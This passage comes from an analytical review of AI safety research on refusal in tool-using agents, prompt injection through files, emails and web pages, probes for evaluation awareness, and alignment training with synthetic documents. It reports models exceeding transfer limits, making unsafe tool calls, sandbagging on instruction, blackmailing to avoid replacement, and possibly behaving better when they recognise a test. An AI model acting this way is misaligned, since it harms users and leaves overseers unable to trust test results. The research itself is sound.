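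With the tool, Llama broke or tried to break the rules in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguous ones, which described the transfer as something like an internal correction. Mistral did so in 0% of plain requests and 76% of ambiguous ones. Without the tool, the models could break the rules only by recommending a forbidden transfer, which Llama never did. Mistral did so in 18% of the requests that required arithmetic and 18% of those that described an emergency, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models. Mistral's violation rate for emergencies was also 18% with the tool, so there was no gap in that category.

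The gap is large in the other categories, but it is a gap between advice and action. A model that cannot make transfers can do little except explain the rule.

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on personal agents. In each case, the user asks for ordinary office work, and an attacker has hidden harmful content in a file of working instructions, an email or a web page that the agent reads during the task. The tests covered 120 cases and five models, with 2,520 trials in total. Attacks succeeded in 40% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% with GPT-5.1. The average success rate was highest for instruction files (69.4%), followed by emails (60.5%) and web pages (38.4%).

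The paper concludes that models that refuse harmful chat requests comply when the attack is indirect, but its experiment had no chat condition. Adding one would be hard because the user's own request is harmless. The closest the experiment came to changing form alone was a change in the agent framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. Attacks on Claude succeeded in 40.0% of cases in one framework and 48.6% in another. With at most 120 cases in each, this difference could be due to chance.

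Longer conversations made the agents more vulnerable. In a sample of financial cases, attacks on Claude succeeded 50.0% of the time with 10 turns and 77.5% with 64. Wei and colleagues think a longer history makes the agent trust its workplace more. The longer conversations may also have given it more opportunities to leak data.

### The same request with and without tools

Two later studies compared chat and tool versions of the same harmful requests. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of the AgentHarm tasks fixed and changed the surrounding instructions. They criticise the bank experiment for having no condition in which the model can see a tool but has to answer in words, and they include one in their own experiment. The table gives refusal rates for five of their eight models.

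| Model | Chat | Agent-style instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling the models that they were agents made little difference to refusal. Showing them the relevant tools lowered refusal in all eight models, even though the instructions asked for an answer in words. The last column is harder to interpret because ordering a model to carry out the task adds pressure to comply.

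The measure of refusal also differed between conditions. An AI judge decided whether a chat reply was a refusal, but when the model had tools, the researchers checked whether it had called a tool the task required. A model without tools might say that it cannot send emails, and a judge could mistake this for a refusal on principle. Refusal rates for harmless tasks in the same conditions would show how often that happens.

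The models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests when the input changed from chats to tool tasks. A harmfulness direction computed from chats separated harmful from harmless tool inputs with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91. Directions computed separately from chats and from tool inputs had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71, although repeated estimates from the same kind of input agreed almost perfectly. So the two directions differ, but each still carries information about harm in the other setting.

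The tool inputs had also moved along the harmfulness direction, but no more than along random directions. This looks like a general displacement and not a specific loss of the harm signal. Models nevertheless needed a higher harmfulness score before they refused. In the third of requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools. One can describe this with a rule that has a second term. If s is the harmfulness score and t measures how strongly the activations reflect the presence of tools, the model refuses when

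s > τ + κt

With τ = 2 and κ = 2, the model refuses a request that scores 3 in chat, where t = 0 and the threshold is 2, but not with tools, where t = 1 and the threshold is 4. Poor coverage in alignment training, or training that rewarded the model for completing tasks with tools, could produce this higher threshold. Part of the apparent change in threshold could also be an offset in the scores. If tools raise the scores of harmful and harmless requests alike, the same score in chat and with tools no longer indicates the same harm.

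In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to directly restore a model's chat score along a refusal direction during tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, including 384 harmful requests in matched chat and tool versions. Automatic checks flagged unsafe tool calls, such as those requesting protected data or omitting a required approval. They then took tool runs that had ended in an unsafe call, replaced the score with its value from the matching chat, and ran the model again.

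| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, among requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls that stopped after the chat score was restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 34% |

The score was lower with tools in every model except Llama, and in all five models a low score predicted an unsafe call, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.86. But in four models, patching the score back to its chat value stopped only a minority of unsafe calls. The rule above suggests that this is because patching restores s but leaves κt in place, so the threshold stays high. In most cases where patching did stop an unsafe call, the model made no tool call at all, and at least 80% of the calls that patched models still made were unsafe.

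These results have two weaknesses. The direction was not a reliable refusal direction in every model, since ablating it made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful chat requests more often. The tool prompts also mentioned specific tools while the chat prompts did not, so wording changed along with the availability of tools, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the two.

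Agents that take several steps may refuse less partly because the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that read both images and text also refuse less when they use tools, and gives this as part of the explanation. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer restored some of the lost refusals, which supports that explanation.

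### Signs of harm in fine-tuned agents

Developers often turn a chat model into an agent by fine-tuning it on examples of completed tasks. Hahm and colleagues found that this can make a model more dangerous even when every example is harmless. After training on web navigation, Llama-3.1-8B completed 22.4% of ordinary web tasks, up from 2.4%, but it also completed 61.9% of harmful ones, up from 23.8%.

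Some of the additional harm comes from greater skill, because a model has to be able to navigate a website to misuse it. Refusal rates are a better measure of safety, and they changed less consistently. Llama's refusal rate on harmful web tasks fell from 31.8% to 7.9%, but the rates of the other two open models rose slightly. All three refused fewer harmful coding tasks. The web agents were also instructed to try not to reject the user's demands, which may have kept refusals low throughout.

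This change is weight drift, but the researchers' probes also compare different positions in the input within one fixed model. They trained each probe on harmful and harmless chat requests, using activations averaged over the whole input, and applied it to 70 harmful web tasks. A positive score means the activations resemble those of harmful requests.

| Fine-tuned model | Average over the input | Last token before the reply | Last token after adding a safety prefix |
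|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.14 | −4.87 | 2.29 |
| GLM-4-9B | 3.93 | −6.88 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.45 | −8.18 | 3.91 |

The probes responded strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools", but their scores were negative at the position where the model begins its reply. Hahm and colleagues conclude that the agents still represent harm but do not use this information when they start to act. That would fit the weak-signal explanation. But the probes were trained on averages over whole inputs, so a low score at one token could be an offset that affects every task, harmful or not. The table averages scores over harmful tasks only, so it cannot rule this out.

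The safety prefix is a sentence of off-policy text placed at the start of the model's reply, such as one that commits the model to helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones. Another model proposed candidates, and the researchers kept the one that best led the model to refuse harmful tasks while still completing harmless ones. On average, the chosen prefixes raised refusals by 68.3 percentage points on harmful web tasks and 44.6 points on harmful coding tasks, with little loss of performance on harmless tasks.

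Position mattered a great deal. Llama refused 79.4% of harmful web tasks with a prefix, but only 14.3% with a similar sentence at the end of the user's prompt. The probe's score at the last token was positive with the prefix and negative with the other sentence. But the prefix mentions harm and refusal, so its words could have raised the score without changing how the model represents the task.

Steering was much less selective than the prefix. Adding the probe's direction to Llama's activations raised refusals of harmful tasks from 6% to 96%, but at the same strength the model also refused 98% of harmless tasks. The prefix seems to have made the model use a distinction it could already draw, whereas steering pushed it towards refusing all tasks.

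### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

An agent can also cause harm when nobody has asked for anything harmful, for example by paying an invoice that the user only wanted it to review. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, asked whether models represent this kind of danger the same way they represent harmful content.

In 180 pairs of transcripts, every message and the final tool call were identical, and only the schema of the called tool differed. In one pair, an agent passes a user's name and password to a tool for logging in to Twitter. The safe version's schema labels the two fields clearly, while the unsafe version's schema calls them "u" and "p" without a description, so nothing shows which field should hold the password. Another 258 pairs tested harmful content, with the same scenario and tools in both transcripts but a harmful answer in only one.

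The researchers tested three guard models (guardrails) and measured how often each gave the unsafe transcript in a pair the higher score, where guessing would give 50%. The guards' final outputs were right more than 70% of the time on harmful content, but no better than chance on unsafe tool use. Directions computed from the guards' internal activations were right 94% of the time on tool use at the best layer, and similar directions in general-purpose models reached 98%.

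The signal was strongest in the intermediate layers and weakened towards the last one, from which a guard produces its label. Jiao and Anderson trained a separate probe on six sets of agent transcripts. It also worked best at an intermediate layer, 22 of 36, but was only slightly less accurate at the last. A guard can therefore contain the relevant information and still give the wrong label, which matters for monitors that read activations in deployed systems.

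To check that the direction was not just detecting a badly written schema, the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called. Accuracy fell to 54%, so the direction depends on whether the agent used the altered tool. It may still represent something narrower than danger, such as a call to a poorly documented tool. None of these pairs involved an agent exceeding its permissions.

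The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly perpendicular in most layers. Noise does not explain this, because directions computed from separate halves of the set of pairs of the same kind had similarities of 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. Jiao and Anderson conclude that the two risks have largely separate representations, so a probe for one should not replace a probe for the other.

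A further test adds less support than it seems to. Using transcripts from a single dataset, the researchers removed the direction that separates all unsafe transcripts from harmless ones, then computed a new direction for each risk. Each had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 on its own risk but only 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. Suppose that a and b are the differences between each unsafe group's average and the harmless average, and that a fraction p of the unsafe transcripts belongs to the first group. If the researchers used a difference of means, as they did elsewhere, the direction they removed was

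c = pa + (1 − p)b

Removing everything along c leaves a′ and b′, which must satisfy

pa′ + (1 − p)b′ = 0

The two remaining directions are then exactly opposite, so each tends to rank the other risk backwards. This would happen for any two risks whose original directions were not parallel.

The main result shows how safety training aimed at harmful content could miss unsafe tool use entirely. But it doesn't show representational drift either. A harmful answer and a careless tool call are different things, so one would expect a model to represent them differently.

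### Characters that weaken in emails

Drift could affect a model's character as well as its refusals. In a 2026 experiment, researchers gave tasks with tools to versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B that developers had trained on chats to adopt ten characters, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. Each task ended with the model sending an email, and the researchers tested whether a classifier could identify the character from the email's text.

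On ordinary chat replies, the classifier's average F1 was 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. On the emails it fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, compared with about 0.09 for guessing. Training in chat had therefore partly carried over to the emails, but the characters were much harder to recognise there.

The classifier was trained only on chat replies, so it may have been worse at recognising characters in emails. A model might also have good reason to leave sarcasm out of a message it sends on someone's behalf. In a follow-up test, the models drafted the same kind of email without tools. Most of the drop disappeared, so the tools and their instructions seem to matter more than the email format. But sending an email and drafting one for the user to read are different tasks, and the experiment did not measure activations.

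### Harm that depends on permission

The drift explanation assumes that a chat request and an agent's task can mean the same thing. They don't in the cases Li and Zhao describe, because harm there depends on permissions that aren't in the text, so those cases are not examples of drift.

Li and Zhao also point out that a request to delete an account may be legitimate when it comes from the account's owner but an attack when it appears on a web page. They describe a model that developers had trained to resist such attacks. After the training, it deleted accounts in 78% of attacks that presented the deletion as a routine test, whereas the original model had refused. They interpret this to mean that the training taught the model to look for suspicious words rather than consider who was giving the instruction.

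This example also counts against the strongest version of the argument. The original model refused when given the same text, so the text must have contained enough information for a refusal. Transcripts often record that an instruction came from an email or a web page, even if they don't show whether the sender is trustworthy.

The argument also fails to explain several of the experiments above. In the bank experiment, the $1,000 limit was in the prompt, and Llama still exceeded it. Most AgentHarm tasks are plainly harmful, whatever permissions the user has, so missing information cannot explain why Rodríguez and colleagues saw refusals fall when tools became visible. The invoice case is intermediate, because the user's words set the limit, but one has to compare them with the payment to see that the agent exceeded it.

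The argument is strongest for ordinary tasks with unstated limits. Li and Zhao cite tests in which leading models, with no attacker present, kept to the least access they needed in under 15% of requests. They suggest that tools with broad powers are easier to call because they often require fewer details. For example, a tool that works on a whole account doesn't need the name of a folder. This would be a failure of judgement or training, and it could happen even when the input is close to the examples used in alignment training.

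Even when a chat request and an agent's task differ in meaning, the difference rarely justifies carrying out the task if the model would refuse the chat request. Committing a fraud is at least as harmful as explaining one, so a model that refuses to explain a fraud should also refuse to commit it. If the model is more willing to commit the fraud than to explain it, that is an alignment failure, but researchers would need further evidence to attribute the failure to representational drift.

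### What matched versions could show

A better experiment would use a harmful and a harmless version of each task, each with and without tools. All four versions would use the same wording for the request and include any permissions. In the chat versions, the model would write out the tool call it would make, so that one automatic check could score every reply. The harmless versions would show whether a model refused because the task was harmful or because it could not do it.

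The experiment also needs a condition with tools that are irrelevant to the request. A model asked to send a threatening email might be given only tools for checking the weather and converting currencies, with schemas as long as those of real email tools. The input would then look like an agent's transcript, but the model would be no more able to cause harm than in a chat. If it still refused less often than in a chat, the new form alone would be enough to cause the failure, and representational drift would become a serious candidate. If refusals fell only when the model had a tool for sending email, the ability to act would be the more likely cause. Rodríguez and colleagues always included the relevant tools alongside the generic ones, so their results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

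## Synthetic text and whether its lessons reach real use

Most of the agent tests above take place in invented settings, such as a simulated bank. Developers also train models on invented text, usually written by another model. This text includes documents that describe how a good AI behaves, such as made-up news articles and stories. It also includes simulated conversations in which an assistant gives safe replies.

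Synthetic text may differ from real use in ways that a model can recognise. If the model represents synthetic text in a separate region of activation space, good behaviour learned from it might not appear in real conversations. Good results on a synthetic test might also not predict how the model behaves in real use.

A short calculation shows how misleading a test could be. Let q be the share of test runs that a model treats as tests, a its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and b its rate in the runs it treats as real. The test measures:

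m = qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a on inputs it recognizes as tests and at rate b on other inputs, and it recognizes a fraction q of test inputs. In real use, its rate would be close to b. If a is zero and the test finds a rate of 5%, b is 10% when q is 0.5 and 50% when q is 0.9. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, and several groups have looked for it in activations.

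### Probes that separate tests from real requests

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) computed directions in Llama-3.3-70B that separate test contexts from real use. The direction that generalised best had an AUC of 0.816 on a separate set of labelled prompts, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. The researchers then applied it to four sets of prompts that others had designed to test for deception. It classified 37% of one set as test-like, and between 81% and 100% of the other three. Some of the sets included dialogues that another model had scripted, and the dialogues in which the assistant deceived someone tended to look more test-like than the honest ones.

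The direction had little effect on behaviour. When the researchers told Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along directions of this kind recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding prompt text that suggested the model was in deployment recovered 83%.

Probes like these may be detecting layout. Benchmark questions often follow a rigid template, such as four lettered options, and real messages rarely do. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from real chat messages of similar length. Another model then rewrote some of the real messages in benchmark format. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that the probe classified as a test.

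| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Real messages | Real messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and real messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Rewriting real messages in an academic tone, without a template, had almost no effect on the standard probe, so the probe was responding to the template and not to formal language.

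Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four kinds learned to recognise the context itself. The evidence for this is weaker, because the conversational test items were opening lines from a single collection of dialogues that was also used in training. The probe could have learned to recognise the collection without detecting anything about testing.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls for layout with 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair reads like a user's request for help, and the other presents the same task as a test. A direction computed from these pairs can't rely on a template, but it may respond mainly to explicit mentions of testing, which many real test prompts lack. The same uncertainty affects *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), which uses contrast pairs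 from Nguyen and colleagues. According to Devbunova, that paper reports that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. This might be only because larger models represent the typical features of a benchmark more clearly.

### Turning activations into text

A probe finds only the property that a researcher trained it to find. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that puts the content of an activation into words without labelled examples. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short explanation of it. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and computes a new activation, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the two activations similar:

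loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. At first, the verbalizer produced nonsense because it had never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text behind each activation, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

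The loss does not require explanations to be true. They often invent details, such as a quotation that is not in the text, though they usually get the theme right. To check that explanations relate to what the model does, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet. The explanation at the end of that line suggested the model would rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

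They then looked for signs of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they generated explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any explanation referred to a test or benchmark. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai. Two of 50 real coding transcripts also counted as showing awareness, but both were about designing evaluations.

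These rates are not estimates of q. Because one explanation in 50 is enough, a small chance per token becomes a much larger rate per transcript. If each explanation independently has a probability p of mentioning a test, then:

share of transcripts counted as aware = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

A p of only 0.6% is enough to produce a rate of 26%. The method can also miss awareness that the model has put into words. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is given a chance to blackmail him. The model openly stated suspicion in more transcripts of this test than the method counted as aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

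In one such comparison, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. The awareness rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were within noise. This comes close to giving a model the same request in two forms, but the rewriting can also remove the benchmark's template. An explanation that refers to the "swebench task format" counts as awareness, so part of the drop may come from the kind of layout change that Devbunova studied.

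Steering provides separate evidence. The researchers computed a direction by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matched control. Moving activations along this direction raised the rate at which the verbalizer mentioned testing on all six evaluations they tried, and moving them the other way lowered it. Some of this effect may be automatic, since a verbalizer reading an activation with a "testing" direction added should mention testing more often.

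Together, the results are good evidence that Opus 4.6 represents many tests differently from ordinary use. But they concern internal representations and do not establish that this difference makes the model behave better on tests.

### Probes trained on invented examples

Probes trained on synthetic text can work well on natural text, which suggests that synthetic text does not occupy a region entirely of its own. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write messages about situations with high or low stakes, such as a dangerous building site or a choice of restaurant. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for these messages and tested them on six other datasets, five of them natural text, including medical records and conversations about mental health. The average AUC was above 0.91.

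The test was easier than real use in some respects. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers removed examples that it rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. A probe could therefore score well by reproducing how GPT-4o labels high stakes, although people who checked some of the labels largely agreed with them.

With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes messages, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones. This isn't necessarily a failure of transfer. If both groups of scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, an AUC of 0.91 corresponds to a gap of 1.9σ between their averages. A 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold 2.33σ above the low-stakes average, so the expected share of high-stakes messages caught is:

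Φ(1.9 − 2.33) ≈ 33%

The best monitor based on a full language model caught 55%.

As with low-resource languages, adding a few labelled examples from the target setting, here 32, noticeably improved the probes. Even with 256 such examples, probes also trained on synthetic messages did better than probes trained on the new examples alone. Synthetic and natural messages must therefore share much of the signal for high stakes.

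Lessons from synthetic text may transfer less well when they concern the model's own behaviour, such as lying. Lie detectors often train on off-policy text, meaning lies written by a person or another model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) points out that a model choosing to lie may have different activations from one reproducing an existing lie. As an alternative, it has the model write its own truthful and deceptive answers, which produced a verified pair for about 90% of prompts. The prompts still have to induce the lie, so these examples may also differ from spontaneous deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trains probes on instructed and spontaneous lies and tests each probe on the other kind of lie. It also finds that being able to detect deception doesn't always mean being able to control it.

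Off-policy text does not always produce different activations from text the model generates itself. In the study of role-play in Gemma, for instance, replayed scripts reversed the factuality direction much as the model's own conversation did.

### Where models put facts from invented documents

A related question is whether a model represents what documents teach it about itself in the same way as ordinary knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this with false facts. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with a claim, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model applied many such claims in tasks that looked nothing like the documents, such as writing code for a smart oven.

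For a stricter internal test, the researchers used synthetic documents to teach 20 false facts and 20 true ones to Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on 59 subjects, then tested them on one other subject. The true facts were an important control, because a probe that only recognised content from synthetic documents would misclassify them.

The probes identified most of the false facts as false. They missed every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events that never happened. So the model represented the most believable false facts much like genuine knowledge, but the probes could still distinguish claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, from true ones.

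Synthetic documents still left traces. When the researchers removed the true synthetic facts from the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the false ones, probably because it could then use signs that a fact came from synthetic text. One probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

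*Alignment pretraining could backfire* suggests such traces could matter more in capable models. A model that recognised documents about well-behaved AIs as attempts to shape it might come to mistrust its developers. The essay calls this speculative. Synthetic text also has many ordinary uses in training, so recognising it would not necessarily give a model reason for mistrust. Slocum and colleagues found that their method still worked on models that knew about it. But they implanted facts, and a model might treat documents about its own values differently.

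### Documents about how an AI should behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested such documents by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and adding synthetic stories, articles and papers about AIs in high-stakes situations. With documents in which the AI acted well, the model chose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions 9% of the time, compared with 45% without them. On questions that had no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The models then received the same further training, which included safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time with the documents and 34% without them.

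OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, used the same collection of documents on a larger model and found much less benefit. Midtraining is a stage between pre-training and the training that turns a model into an assistant. One copy was trained on documents about AIs acting well, another on documents about AIs acting badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training in subjects such as mathematics and code, with no safety examples.

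On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copies scored in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On most chat tests, the copies that had received good and bad examples scored about the same. On agentic tests, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI reports that the effects tended to disappear with reasoning training, and that further reinforcement learning improved behaviour on nearly all the chat tests, whichever documents the model had received.

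Li, Wichers and colleagues obtained a very different result in *Model Spec Midtraining*, an Anthropic study from May 2026. They trained a model on documents discussing a specification, a developer's statement of how a model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the model on simple conversations that followed the specification, and tested it as an email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can take harmful actions to prevent this.

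| | OpenAI | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One about the size of o4-mini | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B |
| Documents | 230,000 per copy, about AIs acting well or badly (340 million tokens) | Discussions of a specification and its reasons (41 million tokens) |
| Later training | Reasoning, with no safety examples | Simple chats that follow the specification |
| Tests | Multiple-choice, chat and agentic | Agentic, with a threat of replacement |
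| Main result | Clear effect only close to the documents | Harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 |
| What they measured | Behaviour | Behaviour |

The later training is probably the most important difference. In the Anthropic study, neither the documents nor the chats alone came close to the combined result. Chats alone left rates of 48% in Qwen2.5 and 14% in Qwen3, even when they included written reasoning about the specification. OpenAI's model never received chats demonstrating the behaviour described in its documents, so OpenAI's experiment is closer to using documents alone.

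A smaller experiment shows how documents and chats might work together. Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on identical conversations in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to American values. Each copy then applied the value from its documents to new subjects. The documents seem to have determined what each copy learned from the ambiguous conversations.

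The tests also differ in how closely they resemble the training. An agent's email task looks unlike a simple chat, but the specification in the Anthropic study dealt specifically with self-preservation and protecting one's goals, which the tests cover. OpenAI used a version of the blackmail scenario from the same earlier research on agents. It was the only chat test on which the copy trained on good examples clearly did better than the one trained on bad examples, so the two studies agree best where their tests are most alike. However, both copies did better on it than the copy trained without extra documents, which suggests that training on documents about AI risk helped regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

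OpenAI also ran a test much closer to real use, in which each copy wrote the next reply in ChatGPT conversations likely to elicit deception. The good and bad documents led to similar scores. Li and colleagues report no comparable test on real conversations.

Heavy reasoning training may also reduce the value of the documents. After training on up to 80,000 chats that included written reasoning, Qwen3 behaved almost as well without the documents as with them. Both rates of bad behavior were near zero, so the test could not reveal a difference, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method might not help after extensive reasoning training.

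OpenAI also raises the possibility that documents about AI safety make models better at recognising tests. In the formula for m, this would increase q, which could lower the measured rate without improving behaviour in real use. The same concern applies to the Anthropic result. Neither study measured activations, so neither can show whether the documents changed the model's values or its representation of the test. They also can't show whether OpenAI's documents failed to transfer because the model represented them separately from chats and agentic tasks.

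A later project suggests that the Anthropic method can work in a larger commercial model, but not easily. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits and on chats that demonstrated them. It then ran four safety tests unlike the training data, including agentic tasks and long conversations with a simulated user with delusions. The chats improved results on all four tests, and the documents improved results on most of them. Early versions of the documents taught the model to list the traits without reliably showing them in conversation, and several attempts severely damaged its abilities.

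Models can also apply lessons from synthetic text too broadly. In one early version, the Google DeepMind researchers wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

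## Whether displacement causes the failure or accompanies it

Models often behave worse on translated requests, long documents and agent tasks. Where researchers have measured activations, such inputs often lie in an unusual part of activation space. This displacement could cause the worse behavior, or both could result from something else, such as poor comprehension of the request. To test whether displacement is the cause, researchers have to change the activations while keeping the meaning of the input fixed.

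### What each kind of test can show

A correlation between distance and failure is the weakest evidence that displacement causes the failure, because something else could cause both. Even if displacement does cause the failure, the total distance may correlate only weakly with it if most of that distance lies in directions that don't affect the model's refusals and a small part determines whether the model fails.

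Arditi and colleagues ablated a direction on English prompts, which the model handles well, and found that refusal of those prompts depends on it. Ablation on such inputs can't show whether the direction is missing from the model's activations on a Hausa prompt.

Steering changes how the model represents the unfamiliar inputs. Adding the harmfulness direction restored many refusals in low-resource languages, which shows that the later layers can still turn a high score into a refusal. It does not show that a low score caused the original failure, because steering can also compensate for a fault elsewhere. The hypothetical request from earlier scores 3 both in chat and with tools, but the presence of tools raises the threshold for refusal from 2 to 4. Adding 2 along the harmfulness direction raises the score to 5, and the model refuses even though the score had never fallen.

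Patching between matched inputs replaces the researcher's choice of strength with a measured amount. If s(plain) is a request's score in its familiar form and s(new) is its score in the unfamiliar one, patching the score means:

h(new) ← h(new) + (s(plain) − s(new)) r̂

In the example, the two scores are equal, so the patch adds nothing and the model still complies. This correctly rules out a drop in score as the cause. If the score had fallen from 3 to 1 while the threshold stayed at 2, the patch would have added 2 and restored the refusal. Gupta and colleagues ran this kind of test on agents, and most unsafe tool calls continued in four of their five models.

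Many experiments patch whole activations instead of a single score, so they need control patches to separate the effect of the score from the effect of everything else in the patch. One control is a patch from a harmless request in the familiar form, which supplies the format without the harm. If this patch also stops the bad behaviour, a missing harm signal is not the explanation. Patching from the unfamiliar run into the familiar one should make refusals disappear if the missing signal causes the failure.

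The table ranks the tests from weakest to strongest as evidence that displacement caused a failure.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Distance correlates with failure | The two occur together | Whether something else produces both |
| Ablation on familiar inputs | Refusal of those inputs depends on the direction | Whether unfamiliar inputs lack it |
| Steering on unfamiliar inputs | A high score still leads to refusal | Whether a low score caused the failure |
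| Patching whole activations from a matched input | Something in those activations makes the difference | Which part of them matters |
| Patching only the score, with controls | The model would have refused if the score had not dropped | Why the score dropped |

### Text rewritten by a reversible rule

*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, from September 2026, reports the most direct test so far. The researchers rewrote prompts with a fixed rule that makes English unrecognisable but can be reversed exactly, so no information is lost. This avoids the doubts about translation quality that affect studies of low-resource languages.

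Models can't read such text without help. Before any adaptation, Llama3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on rewritten test questions and gave no harmful answers to rewritten requests. The researchers therefore taught some models the rule by fine-tuning and others through examples in the prompt (in-context learning), which leaves the weights unchanged.

Most of the models' abilities then carried over to rewritten text. Llama3-8B answered 63.3% of mathematics problems correctly in plain English and 64.3% in rewritten form, although the fine-tuning had already lowered its plain-English score from 77.7%. Gemini 3 Flash lost at most 7.3 percentage points on any of three ability tests. But Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score fell from 75.0% to 4.7%.

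Safety carried over much less well. The rate of harmful answers rose from 3.7% to 67.7% in Llama3-8B. With in-context learning alone, it rose from 2.3% to 43.0% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 0% to 12.0% in Claude 4 Sonnet.

These figures have a serious confound. A tenth of the material used to teach the models the rule consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers, all in rewritten form, so the models had been trained on examples of the behaviour that the test measured. The researchers also adapted models using only harmless examples.

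| Model | Plain, harmful examples included | Rewritten, harmful examples included | Plain, harmless examples only | Rewritten, harmless examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
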